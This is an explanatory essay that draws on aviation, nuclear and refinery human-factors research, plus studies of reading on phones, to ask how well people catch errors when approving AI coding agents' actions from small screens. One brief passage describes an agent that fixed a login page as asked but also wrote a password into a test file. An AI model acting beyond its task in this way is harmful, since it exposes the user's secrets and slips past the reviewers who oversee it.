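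Olson and Sarter (1999) define two kinds of conflict in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the clearance is unsuitable. It may break a rule or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine but the automation carries it out wrongly, by doing less than the pilot expected, doing more, or doing it in an unexpected way.

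The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially when short of time, and so let the actions go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson gives an example. A controller moves an aircraft to a parallel runway, and the pilot enters the new runway into the computer. In some aircraft, the computer also deletes every altitude limit stored for the approach, because many runway changes reverse the direction of landing and make the old limits useless. Here the limits still apply, and the controller expects the pilot to keep to them. But the pilot is checking for the new runway, sees it, and can miss that the limits are gone.

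Pilots of automated aircraft tend to look at the instruments that will confirm what they expect, rather than scanning all of them in turn as they once did. This works well for noticing that an expected change did not happen, but poorly for noticing a change they had not imagined, because they don't know where to look for it.

The leaking push is an error of this kind, since the agent repaired the login page as asked but also wrote a password into a test file. A card labeled "push a branch" confirms only the part the programmer expected. Even a programmer who opens the diff to check the login code may not look in the test file.

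Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that high trust in air traffic control also made the pilots worse at detecting conflicts. So did low trust in the automation, although one would expect distrust to make people check more. The students in Skitka's experiment also underrated their aid and still followed it, so a person's general opinion of a machine seems to be a poor predictor of whether they will examine a particular proposal.

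Time pressure also matters outside the simulator. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, was rushing after accepting an unplanned straight-in approach. The controller cleared them to a point called Rozo, and they entered the letter R. The computer matched R to a radio beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles away in the opposite direction, and turned the aircraft almost completely around among mountains. According to Olson, the crew took almost a minute to notice, and the aircraft hit a mountain. R was a short name for a place, much like the nickname `origin` on the phone card.

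### What a better display changed

Olson and Sarter showed pilots clearances as text or graphics and varied whether the clearances loaded into the aircraft's computer automatically. Olson's dissertation lists the type of conflict, time pressure and the two kinds of trust among the factors that made detection worse, but not the choice between text and graphics. An earlier experiment found a clearer difference between the two formats.

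Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, had airline pilots fly ten simulated descents each. Pilots received five clearances per descent, two of them faulty. One faulty clearance directed the aircraft into a storm, and the other contained a routing error, such as directions to a runway that did not exist at the destination. Pilots received the clearances by voice, as text on a separate screen, or as graphics on the flight displays. In the most automated version, they could approve a clearance and put it into effect with two keystrokes.

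Pilots detected the most errors with graphics. This makes sense for storms because the proposed route appeared on the same map as the weather radar and visibly ran through the rain. The text version correctly named the points along the route, but pilots had to work out where they were and compare them with the radar. Similarly, in the maze experiment, people caught more of an AI's errors from a drawn route than from a list of turns. The pilots still wanted text and graphics together, and Hahn and Hansman concluded that the two had complementary advantages.

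The experiment also tested whether extra work with a clearance makes pilots more careful. In some descents, pilots had to read the clearance back to the controller, type it into the computer, or both. Hahn and Hansman had expected detection to depend mainly on how many times a pilot went over the information, but they came to think that the kind of review mattered more. Pilots detected errors better when the computer loaded the clearance than when they typed it in. Pilots who type a route check the spelling of each point, and this may take up attention they could have used to ask whether the route made sense. The comparison was a little unfair to typing because the simulator's keyboard differed from a real cockpit's. Reading back seemed to help, but the sample was too small to be sure.

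If this carries over to agents, an app that makes users retype a command before approving it could keep them busy without improving their judgment. It might help more to show them where the branch will go.

In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, however, pilots with automatic loading knew less about the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice that a clearance to descend named an altitude above them, and when the aircraft climbed, some wasted time on the autopilot, which they presumed was faulty. The two results are compatible because they involved different errors. A pilot freed from typing has more time to consider the overall plan and notice that a route goes through a storm. To notice an impossible altitude, a pilot has to compare it with the aircraft's current altitude, which a pilot who enters the numbers is more likely to have in mind.

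Olson also cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the evidence of an error still missed it. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. A record that a reviewer opened the diff is therefore weak evidence that they saw what was in it.

### Small labels that pilots overlooked

An autopilot has many modes, and the same setting can mean different things in different modes. Small text labels on the main flight display, called mode annunciations, show which mode is active. They change when the pilot selects a mode and sometimes when the computer switches modes by itself.

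In a 2007 study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour flight in a full simulator while a device tracked their eyes. The flight included several difficult automation events. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than at the labels that described the automation. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active or missed changes that the computer made by itself. Sometimes they looked at a label but did not work out what it meant for the flight.

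Eye-tracking alone can't show whether people were paying attention. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the 2007 study as evidence that people can look at an indication without being aware of it or understanding it. They can also know about something they haven't looked at directly, so researchers need to compare eye movements with what people report and do.

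In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg wanted to descend at an angle of about three degrees. According to Olson, the autopilot was in a different mode, so their entry set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. Someone who checked only the number would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the mode.

Coding agents also have modes, which set how much an agent may do before asking for approval, and users can change them from a phone app. The cockpit results suggest that a small word at the edge of the screen is a poor way to tell users that their agent has stopped asking.

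### What pilots used to overhear

Controllers and pilots traditionally talk over a shared radio frequency, so each crew hears the instructions to every other aircraft on it. Pilots call this the party line. With data link, the controller instead sends a message to one aircraft. *Flight Crew cooperation during Controller-Pilot Datalink Communication Trials* describes these as short text messages on a screen. Data link relieves crowded frequencies, prevents mishearing and keeps a record that the crew can reread, but crews no longer overhear exchanges with other aircraft.

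Hansman, Pritchett and Midkiff (1995), in *'Party Line' Information Use Studies and Implications for ATC Datalink Communications*, asked pilots to rate the importance of various kinds of overheard information. Of the ratings, 42% were "critical", the highest score, and another 28% were the next highest. Pilots valued overheard information most near airports, and they especially valued news of traffic and weather.

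The researchers then tested how seven crews used it in a full flight simulation. They wrote nine events into the background radio chatter. Most events gave crews a clue to a danger or delay that no controller had mentioned to them directly.

| Event that crews could overhear | Crews that did not notice | Noticed but took no action | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft ahead reports wind shear (a sudden change of wind) on the final approach | 0 | 0 | 6 |
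| Aircraft ahead reports turbulence | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Aircraft ahead is slow to leave the runway on which the crew is about to land | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Small aircraft heads for the area where the crew is circling | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Aircraft crosses the runway from which the crew is about to take off | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Crews responded well to weather news, which they heard when they were not busy and could act on without asking anyone. They responded worst to the aircraft crossing their runway, which every crew with a recorded result missed while preparing to take off. Crews that noticed a traffic problem often became more watchful but did nothing else. Hansman and colleagues suggest that these crews were reluctant to assume from overheard talk alone that a controller had made a mistake.

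Pilots therefore seem to have valued the party line more than they could rely on it. But it gave them evidence from outside the message they were answering. A programmer at a desk has similar evidence when they can see the agent's earlier steps, a colleague's chat messages and a failed test. An approval card on a phone, like a data link message, contains only what its sender put in it. Hansman and colleagues recommended using the new system to present the lost traffic and weather information more dependably, rather than simply keeping the radio chatter.

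### Whether experience and instruction help

In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias and on complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of an automated system. They concluded that both affect experts and beginners. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias affects individuals and teams, and training or instructions cannot prevent it.

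One of Skitka's experiments shows what "cannot prevent" means in practice. It used the same simulator with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. On average, they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six chances for each. Skitka tried four remedies:

- Working with a second person made no difference to either kind of error. The second person was also solving multiplication problems, however, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so this was not a test of an independent reviewer with nothing else to do.
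- Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference.
- Telling people that they must check every instruction made no difference either.
- Teaching people about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59. It had no effect on omission errors.

The last remedy, a short lesson about the bias, was worthwhile because it prevented about a third of the commission errors. But people who had just taken it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Omission errors may be harder to reduce. A wrong instruction appears as a message that a trained person can question, but an unreported problem leaves the screen unchanged, so nothing prompts the person to think of the lesson.

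The failure of the "Verify" label suggests that approval cards telling users to check an action carefully may not work either. The label was simple to display, but it did nothing to make checking easier.

Making pilots answerable for their performance had a similarly limited effect in the 1998 study. Performance did not change significantly when the experimenters imposed accountability. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. The result therefore doesn't show that an employer can produce the same feeling by recording names in a log.

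Alberdi et al. (2009) object to describing all such errors as over-reliance. The term implies that people trust the machine too much, which leads organisations to respond with training or new procedures that do not address every cause. For example, an alert may direct someone's eyes in a way that makes them miss an unreported problem, even if they do not trust the machine too much. The cockpit evidence supports this objection, since both the students and the pilots erred despite doubts about the automation.

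### How well the comparison holds

An obvious objection to all these findings is that automated airliners are very safe. Olson puts the accident rate at under two per million departures and credits automation with much of the improvement over the preceding decades. If pilots are bad at approving machine proposals, this seems to have done little harm.

But the safety record measures the whole system, including well-tested machines, controllers on the ground, collision warnings and a second pilot. It shows that automation can make flying safer even when people supervise it imperfectly, but not that pilots catch most bad proposals, because an aircraft's computer makes few of them. The safety of an agent that makes more mistakes, on a computer with fewer other protections, would depend more on its reviewer. Olson also notes that the accident rate had improved little in the 15 years before 2001,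 even as the automation kept improving, and that inappropriate interaction with automation contributed to many accidents.

The consent study had only thirty pilots and the radio study only seven crews, so their results are better evidence of which errors people miss than of exactly how often they miss them. An experiment before Hahn and Hansman's, with only six pilots, suggested that automatic loading might instead make detection worse, but it changed the display and the procedure together, so nobody could tell which caused the result.

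Experimenters also have to include many more errors than a pilot would meet in ordinary flying. People tend to miss rare errors more often than common ones, so real miss rates could be higher than in a simulator, though pilots may take more care when lives depend on them. Errors were also hard to define. Hahn and Hansman left one type of faulty route out of their analysis because controllers often send aircraft on odd detours in busy airspace, and a pilot said that crews near New York "expect anything". An AI agent's bad commands could also be hard to define, because some harmless commands look odd.

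Airlines select pilots carefully, train them on a particular aircraft and test them regularly. Most people who approve an agent's actions have had no training in doing so, and some cannot read the command they are approving. They are probably no better than pilots at noticing that a machine has done more than they asked, and may be worse, but the cockpit studies don't measure the difference.

Users of agents have an easier task in one respect, though, because they usually have more time. A descending aircraft can't stop while the crew thinks, and lack of time was one of the main reasons pilots missed conflicts. But an agent that needs approval to push a branch can usually wait until the programmer is back at a desk. An app takes away this advantage if it makes a request look urgent or treats silence as consent after a minute.

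## What did control rooms lose when wall panels became screens?

An airliner's flight computer shows most of its data only when a pilot calls up the right page. Power stations, refineries and chemical plants moved to the same arrangement on a larger scale when computer screens replaced their walls of gauges, mostly from the late 1970s onwards. Plant operators watch a continuous process rather than answer requests, so their work isn't exactly like approving an agent's actions. But it isolates one problem with small screens, which is that operators can call up the evidence in the system but don't see it until they do.

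### From a wall to a keyhole

Operators in old nuclear control rooms "walked the boards", moving along panels of gauges, alarm lights and switches. In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks On Crew Performance and Safety* (2002), John O'Hara and colleagues call these instruments spatially dedicated, meaning each one is always in the same place and visible to anyone nearby. Operators could scan the panels and recognise familiar patterns with very little effort.

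In a computer-based control room, the operator sits at a console with a few screens. The system may have thousands of display pages and much more data than the wall panels showed. If it has 2,000 pages and the console shows four at a time, 99.8% of the pages are hidden. The engineer David Woods and his colleagues compared this to looking through a keyhole, and the resulting loss of overview is called the keyhole effect.

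Suppose an operator needs to know whether a tank is filling up. On a wall with the two flow gauges side by side, a glance is enough. If the gauges are on different pages, the operator has to:

1. think of the question, although the current page may show nothing odd;
2. remember which page has the other reading;
3. memorise the flow into the tank and change pages;
4. find the flow out and compare it with the remembered figure;
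5. go back, by which time the flow in may have changed.

Designers usually give each system in the plant its own pages, but most everyday tasks involve several systems, so operators may flip repeatedly between the same few pages. Researchers call this display thrashing, and each switch takes attention away from the plant.

In 1984, Woods introduced the term "visual momentum" for what such displays lack. He borrowed it from film editing, where viewers follow a cut easily if the new shot clearly connects to the last one. *Visual Momentum Redux* (2012) defines it as how well an interface helps people move between the information-seeking activities their work requires. When visual momentum is low, people have to work out where they are each time the page changes. Designers can raise it by adding an overview that works like a film's opening wide shot, repeating landmarks across several pages,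 or partly overlapping neighbouring pages.

The old panels had serious faults too. They gave an overview only if their designers put the right instruments where operators would look. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and gauges that could have helped reveal the leak were on the back of a panel, where the operators couldn't see them.

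### What operators did when they were busy

O'Hara and colleagues use the term "interface management" for the work of finding pages, arranging them and keeping track of where one is in the system. They expected this work to cause problems when operators were busy. Operators might spend so much attention on finding pages that they had too little left for the plant, or they might concentrate on the plant, stop looking for pages, and make decisions without information that was a few keystrokes away.

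The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed specialists from many industries, walked through scenarios at seven process-control facilities, and drew on two simulator studies. They found evidence of both effects. Operators gave interface management a low priority and frequently didn't do it. They often preferred to use whatever was already on their screens rather than retrieve the best display for the task. Some kept to a fixed set of pages, which worked like a small wall panel. In control rooms with both screens and the old panels, operators frequently went back to the panels when a situation became difficult.

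The overview of the research uses the word "frequently" but gives no count, so a designer can't tell from it whether busy operators skip a tenth of their searches or most of them. O'Hara and colleagues also found very few earlier studies of the question in complex workplaces. Their evidence is better for showing that operators skip searches across industries than for predicting how often they do.

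Operators were reluctant to search even when they had time. Some didn't know where the information was, or that it existed. Others thought searching wouldn't be worth the effort, as the simple model of checking effort would predict. Many said they had been trained poorly or not at all in finding and arranging displays. At one plant described in a companion volume from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, operators had special lessons on using the light pen and keyboard, but learned most interface management while practising operational tasks.

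A team of specialists judged whether any of this could affect safety by considering a hypothetical plant that replaced its conventional control room equipment with computerised displays, procedures and controls. They concluded that the change was "likely to be potentially safety significant". The threshold for that conclusion was low, since it required an answer of "likely" to only one of seven questions. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission took the result as a reason to review such designs carefully, not as proof that they were unsafe.

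### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without removing any. The tower overflowed, the rising pressure opened its relief valves, and liquid shot out of a vent stack, forming a vapour cloud. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

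The board operator, who ran the unit from a control room, had a false reading of the liquid level. The gauge covered only a short span near the bottom of the tower. About 16 minutes before the explosion, it showed 7.9 feet and falling, when the liquid was at 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the glass that workers outside could have used to check the level was too dirty to read.

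The operator could still have discovered the problem from the flows, using a calculation called a material balance:

change in the amount of liquid = (flow in − flow out) × time

An operator can work out how fast the tower is filling from the flows in and out, without relying on the level gauge. The tower held about 154,800 gallons when full. If, for illustration, 40,000 gallons an hour flow in and nothing flows out, a nearly empty tower fills in less than four hours. But the control system showed the flow in and the flow out on separate screens and did not calculate the balance. The start-up procedure neither required the operator to calculate it nor explained how.

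The Board concluded that separate screens made the imbalance less obvious, and listed the display as one of seven underlying factors in the overfilling. The others were faulty level instruments, a lack of supervision and staff, poor communication between shifts, fatigue, inadequate training, and outdated procedures. The Board did not assign weights to the seven, so the list doesn't show how much the display contributed. The Board also looked beyond the control room, to years of cost-cutting and to warnings that managers had failed to act on effectively.

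A better display might not have been enough. The operator believed he had been told not to send the heavy liquid to storage because the tanks were full, so seeing no flow out might not have alarmed him. He also expected the level to fall as the tower heated up, which made the false reading plausible. A material balance beside the level reading would at least have shown that the tower was gaining liquid while its level appeared to fall. But he had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, usually slept five to six hours a night, and was responsible for three units without a second board operator to help with the start-up. Someone that tired may miss such a contradiction or accept the first explanation that comes to mind.

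The Board criticized the display's arrangement, not its size. Both flow readings were available, but putting them on separate pages made them harder to compare.

### Milford Haven, 1994

A similar accident had happened in Wales eleven years earlier. On 24 July 1994, after an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

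Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated the accident. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists screens that lacked the necessary overviews, and so many alarms that operators responded less effectively. It also lists a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Like the American investigators, the regulator does not say how much of the accident was due to the displays.

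The lack of an overview and the flood of alarms probably made each other worse. When most pages are out of sight, an operator relies on alarms to know which one to open. Hundreds of alarms point to many pages at once, and without an overview the operator can't easily see which alarms have the same cause.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites Milford Haven as a precedent for Texas City. The Welsh refinery's screens also showed the process in separate sections and did not calculate a material balance, which its operators did not know how to calculate themselves. In 1997 the British regulator recommended that control systems include an overview of the process and, where appropriate, summaries of the material balance. In 2005 the screens for the Texas City unit had neither an overview nor a material balance summary.

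### Bringing the evidence back into view

The most direct remedy is an overview display, which keeps the most important readings visible whichever other pages are open. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends considering enough screens for operators to leave some on the same page. It notes that designers often choose the number of monitors before they know what information operators will need to see at once. Fewer screens cost less and take up less room, but operators then spend more time searching, especially in emergencies, when they are most likely to feel short of time.

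Designers can also reduce the number of searches. They can build a page around a task, such as an emergency procedure, so that readings from several systems appear together, and they can let an operator open the relevant page directly from an alarm. Denser pages help too. They look crowded at first, but operators in one study came to like them and use them well with experience. The most useful advice in the research may be to assume that operators will sometimes not search at all, and to make the page already in front of them good enough to work from.

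Computer displays can make operators' work easier when they supplement an existing control room. In a separate study for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, researchers observed crews handling simulated disturbances after a conventional nuclear control room gained computer-based procedures, a new alarm system and graphic displays of the plant. The new systems supported the crews' performance, reduced their workload and were popular. Because they were added to a conventional room, the study is weaker evidence about what happens when screens replace wall panels.

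Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design around 1990 to help operators deal with faults that no designer had foreseen. Besides collecting readings in one place, an ecological display shows the relations that must hold among them, such as the material balance. In their example of a water tank, one bar shows the flow in, another shows the flow out, and a line joins the ends of the two bars. The line is vertical when the level should be steady and slopes when the tank should be filling or draining, so the operator can see an imbalance without subtracting one flow from the other.

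The approach suits unforeseen faults because different faults can break the same relation. A leak, an unmetered inflow and a faulty gauge can all make the measured level disagree with the measured flows. An alarm designer has to anticipate each fault, but a display of the balance between level and flows can reveal any of the three. The display still depends on sensors, though, and may show that something is wrong without showing which reading to distrust.

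*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested these displays in a full simulator of a 1,200-megawatt nuclear plant. Six licensed crews from an identical plant each worked through six scenarios using three kinds of display: a screen version of the original wall panels, an improved version with extra graphics and small trend graphs, and the ecological displays. All three had the same general layout and alarms, so the experiment mainly compared ways of presenting evidence rather than screen sizes. The results cover only each crew's turbine operator, because the reactor operators' side of the plant had no ecological displays.

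Plant procedures covered the faults in only half the scenarios. An expert used a list of good responses, prepared in advance, to score the operators during the five to ten minutes before the first alarm and while they dealt with the problem afterwards. Lau and colleagues then adjusted the scores for how demanding the operators had found the work.

Overall, the kind of display made no reliable difference (F = 0.99, p = 0.41). The ecological displays had a marked advantage only in detecting faults before the first alarm when no procedure covered them. This pattern accounted for 12% of the variation in scores (F = 6.08, p = 0.02). In theory, the displays should also have helped people resolve unfamiliar faults, but they did not.

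That one situation matters because the operator has no alarm or procedure showing where to look. But the result comes from six operators, each of whom used each display only once in each type of scenario, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. Unfamiliarity may have put the ecological displays at a disadvantage, since the operators had about seven hours of training for the experiment, while the traditional screens copied panels from their own type of plant.

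The research programme also measured situation awareness, which is how well operators understand what the plant is doing. The ecological displays improved it only when operators could not rely on procedures. In *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Kwok (2007) reports that operators new to the ecological displays had comparable situation awareness with these and the other displays.

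Plants have adopted handheld screens mainly for workers out among the equipment. In the 2010s, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory developed tablet procedures for nuclear field workers, which let them, for example, scan a component's barcode to confirm that it was the right one. These workers have the pump or valve in front of them, so the tablet adds to what they can see. Success in the field would be little evidence that a tablet would work for running the plant, where the screen would be almost the only view of the process.

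### Why the hardest decisions go to people with the least practice

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Those failures tend to be unusual, so handling them requires more skill than the routine work the machine now does. Better displays can only partly solve this problem.

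Operators also acquire that skill through routine work. Controlling a plant by hand teaches them how it responds and gives them quick feedback on every mistake. They get much less practice when they watch a machine do it, and their existing skills fade without use. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, an advantage the next generation would not have. Programmers may face the same problem, since those who have written code for years can recognise a suspicious change that someone who has mostly approved an agent's code would miss.

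Start-ups at Texas City were rare, difficult and largely manual. The unit had only 19 in the five years up to the accident, including the fatal one. The refinery had no simulators for practising abnormal situations, and it had cut its central training staff from 28 to eight. The practice operators did get could be misleading, because the liquid rose above the range of the gauge in 15 of the 19 start-ups and only the last ended in an explosion.

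Bainbridge recommended that operators should not have to switch pages to get the information they need for a single decision, but the Texas City screens were not designed that way. She also argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

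## Do people check less well on phones and watches?

Plant operators often skipped a check that meant changing pages, even at a full-sized console. A phone shows less at once, and people also use it in different places and with different habits. An experiment could measure the device's effect on approvals directly by randomly assigning people to a computer, phone or watch, showing them all the same agent actions, and counting how many bad ones they refuse. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, or any study of approving an agent's actions from a watch.

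A few studies come close to answering this question. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, appointments and travel. Everyone faced the same 18 actions, but the groups differed in which actions needed permission, not in the device they used. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight tasks themselves and oversaw an agent doing eight more, but only people with a desktop computer could take part. *AgentClick* (2026) presents a tool for reviewing an agent's work from another device, but demonstrates it with worked examples instead of a controlled user study.

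The available evidence comes from tasks other than reviewing AI actions, such as reading, judging portraits and diagnosing scans. It is strongest where researchers assigned each person a device, because people who choose to do a task on a phone may differ from those who choose a computer.

### Reading the same text on two screens

Singh, Sumeeth and Miller (2011), in *Evaluating the Readability of Privacy Policies*, tested fifty people on the privacy policies of ten popular websites. They used a cloze test, in which readers fill in words removed from a passage. Nielsen and Budiu, in *Tips for Writing Content For Mobile Users*, report scores of 39% on a desktop-sized screen and 19% on an iPhone-sized one.

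Participants read a single page in a laboratory, with nothing to search for and no distractions, so Nielsen and Budiu attribute the whole difference to screen size. Readers on a small screen face a version of the keyhole effect. They see only a little of the page at a time, and each time they scroll back to check something, they have to find their place again.

In 2010 the psychologists Sanchez and Goolsbee found a similar disadvantage with texts of only about 500 words. When they enlarged the letters on the small screen, people had to scroll more and remembered less.

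The Nielsen Norman Group, a consulting firm, expected to confirm the difference in 2016 but could not. Ward's *A reason to reconsider students' mobile reading* reports that the firm's researchers found no difference in their first trials, looked for flaws in their tests, and got the same result in larger studies. People understood articles slightly better on phones, though the difference was not statistically significant. The easy articles had about 400 words and the hard ones about 990. Information Today's *Reading mobile content* adds that each person read half the articles on each device, so differences between people can't explain the result. Easy articles took about as long on both devices, but hard ones took longer on the phone.

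The researchers suggested that phone screens had improved since the earlier test and that people had become used to reading on them. The texts also differed. Facebook's privacy policy, one of the ten in the 2011 experiment, had 5,789 words, written at university level, when Nielsen and Budiu analysed it. A cloze test may also be more sensitive to a small screen than questions about an article, because readers often need the exact wording of nearby sentences to work out a missing word.

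A code diff is probably more like a privacy policy than a short article, because one word can change its meaning and the line that explains that word may be off the screen. But neither experiment tested code, and both required people to read, whereas someone with an approval request can tap Allow without reading anything. So even if people understand a diff equally well on both devices, they may be less likely to open it on a phone because reading it there takes longer.

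Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, suggest that the device has only a small effect on comprehension. Salmerón, Altamura and colleagues, in *Reading comprehension on handheld devices vs. on paper*, found that people understood less on handheld devices, mostly tablets, than on paper. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation, whether different people used each medium (g = −0.11) or the same people used both (g = −0.10). At that difference, the average reader on a handheld device would score at about the 46th percentile of paper readers.

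However, paper is a poor substitute for a monitor in this comparison. Two earlier meta-analyses found no significant difference between readers' losses on handhelds and on computers. One included 12 handheld studies and the other only two, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

A narrow column doesn't seem harmful in itself. *Enhancing reading skills in at-risk students* describes an experiment that gave struggling readers printed texts with short lines, as on a phone. They read 74 words a minute instead of 62, made about half as many errors, and answered more questions correctly. The rest of the text stays in view on paper, which suggests that losing sight of it is the larger problem on a phone. Code may be an exception, because its long lines break awkwardly in a narrow column.

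### How long people look

In *News Attention in a Mobile Era* (2018), Dunaway, Searles and colleagues used eye-tracking to measure how long people looked at a news story. In their first experiment, 115 students read a six-paragraph story on a computer, tablet or phone. The researchers did not assign the devices by lot, but they considered the assignment "as-if random", meaning unrelated to who the students were. The tablets and phones stood in a dock, and the students could read for as long as they liked.

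In Behavioral Scientist's *Smartphones Make It Easier to Follow the News, but Harder to Comprehend*, students spent an average of 52 seconds reading one news story on a computer, 18 on a phone and 12 on a tablet. Students on mobile devices were also less likely to notice a link to a related story at the bottom. The published results imply that about 84% noticed it on a computer, 54% on a phone and 44% on a tablet. Reviewers could similarly miss a link to the diff on an approval card, although they have more reason to look for it than someone reading the news.

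The tablet's results were about the same as the phone's, with no statistically significant differences between the two. If screen size were the main cause, the tablet's results should have fallen between the phone's and the computer's. This is one reason not to assume that a watch would continue a trend from computer to phone.

The eye-tracking equipment may explain some of the gap in the first experiment, though probably not all of it. The computer's built-in tracker took 120 readings a second, while the external one used with the tablet and phone took 60. But when Dunaway and colleagues repeated the comparison with 56 students, a computer and a tablet, the average reading time was about 66 seconds on both. They suspect that a photograph in the second story held people's attention on the tablet. Despite the similar reading times, 96% noticed a link on the computer and only 54% on the tablet.

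Other results from the same research programme suggest that people on mobile devices were not just being lazy. According to Behavioral Scientist, which described the work before peer review, mobile users remembered fewer facts from the stories, and the gap was wider a day later. Yet their pupils dilated more, which the researchers took as a sign of greater mental effort. Pupils also respond to screen brightness, so this measure is less certain than the memory test.

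People who look at something for less time don't always make a different decision. *Living at the speed of mobile* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 64 people viewed social media news posts on phones. They spent less time on the posts than people in an earlier desktop study, but were no more or less inclined to click on or share them. The comparison is fairly weak because the two groups came from separate experiments run at different times. Clicking and sharing are also matters of taste, so the result can't show whether people on phones made more mistakes.

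Dunaway and colleagues also analysed web traffic for March 2016. A typical visit to a news site was roughly 16% shorter in a phone's browser than on a computer. But phone users who opened a news app spent an average of 7.56 minutes on news, compared with 2.15 minutes for those who used a browser. Both groups had screens of about the same size, so the difference must come largely from the app itself or from the kind of people who install one. Outside the laboratory, such differences can easily outweigh the effect of a device.

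### When people choose their own device

The same difficulty affects the largest recent comparison of how accurately people judge what they see on phones and computers. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) showed 1,664 people 20 portraits each and asked whether each one was a photograph or made by AI. People on computers scored 3.65 percentage points higher than people on phones, which is less than one extra correct answer in 20.

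The published scores imply that computer users did three to four points better on both the photographs and the AI portraits. They were therefore better at telling the two apart (a higher d′), not just more likely to answer "AI". Accuracy also fell faster with age on phones, by about 0.6 points a year compared with 0.2 on computers. Over 40 years, that would be a loss of about 24 points on phones and 9 on computers.

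But participants chose their own device, and only 334 used a computer, few of whom were over 40. Older people did worse on both devices, so some of the 3.65-point gap could be due to the computer group being younger. The older people who did use a computer may also have been unusually comfortable with technology, which would make age appear to matter less on computers.

Kim and Kim could not control screen size, brightness, viewing distance or distractions either. The software that made the portraits mattered more than the device. On phones, people correctly identified 88% of the portraits from Google's Imagen 3 but 80% of those from ChatGPT-4o.

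An experiment with phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link, gives a better idea of how a device might cause errors. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2023), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, worked with a large organisation that was testing its staff. The email said the security system was holding back a message and asked the recipient to release it, so it was quite similar to an approval request. Staff received, at random, a version that showed the link's full address, hid it behind a button, or hid it behind the words "Release held emails".

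| How the email showed the link | Clicked on a computer | Clicked on a mobile device |
|---|---|---|
| Full address | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| Button | 10.9% | 20.2% |
| Linked words | 18.5% | 26.9% |

On a computer, people can see a hidden address by resting the pointer on the link. Seeing the same address on a phone takes more trouble because they have to press and hold the link, a less familiar action that can open it by mistake if they let go too soon. When the address was visible, people clicked about equally often on either device.

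This pattern fits the idea that phones do most harm when seeing the evidence takes an extra step, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Only 31 people with an identifiable device clicked on a visible address. The gap between devices differed for visible and hidden addresses, but that difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). Zhuo and colleagues randomised the emails but not the devices, and they could not identify the device in nearly half the cases. Outlook for Windows also displayed the button as linked words, so they had to move its users from one group to another. Overall, the device had a very small effect (φ = 0.06, where 0.1 counts as small).

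Whether the email showed the link's address affected click rates more than the device did. Across all devices, 5% of people who opened the version with a visible address clicked the link, compared with 13% for the two versions that hid it. A visible address helps only if it is accurate, though. In a trial run with the organisation's IT staff, 3 of 79 people clicked when the email showed the real address, but 11 of 56 did when it disguised the address as a familiar internal one.

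### When doctors read scans on a phone

Doctors can make some difficult judgments on small screens about as well as on large ones. In *The Results of Abdominopelvic Computed Tomography Interpreted via Remote Access*, 16 emergency physicians looked for appendicitis in 120 CT scans, half of which showed signs of it. The researchers scored them by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen scan with appendicitis more suspicious than one without. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The physicians averaged 0.978 on a smartphone and 0.974 on a monitor, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.55).

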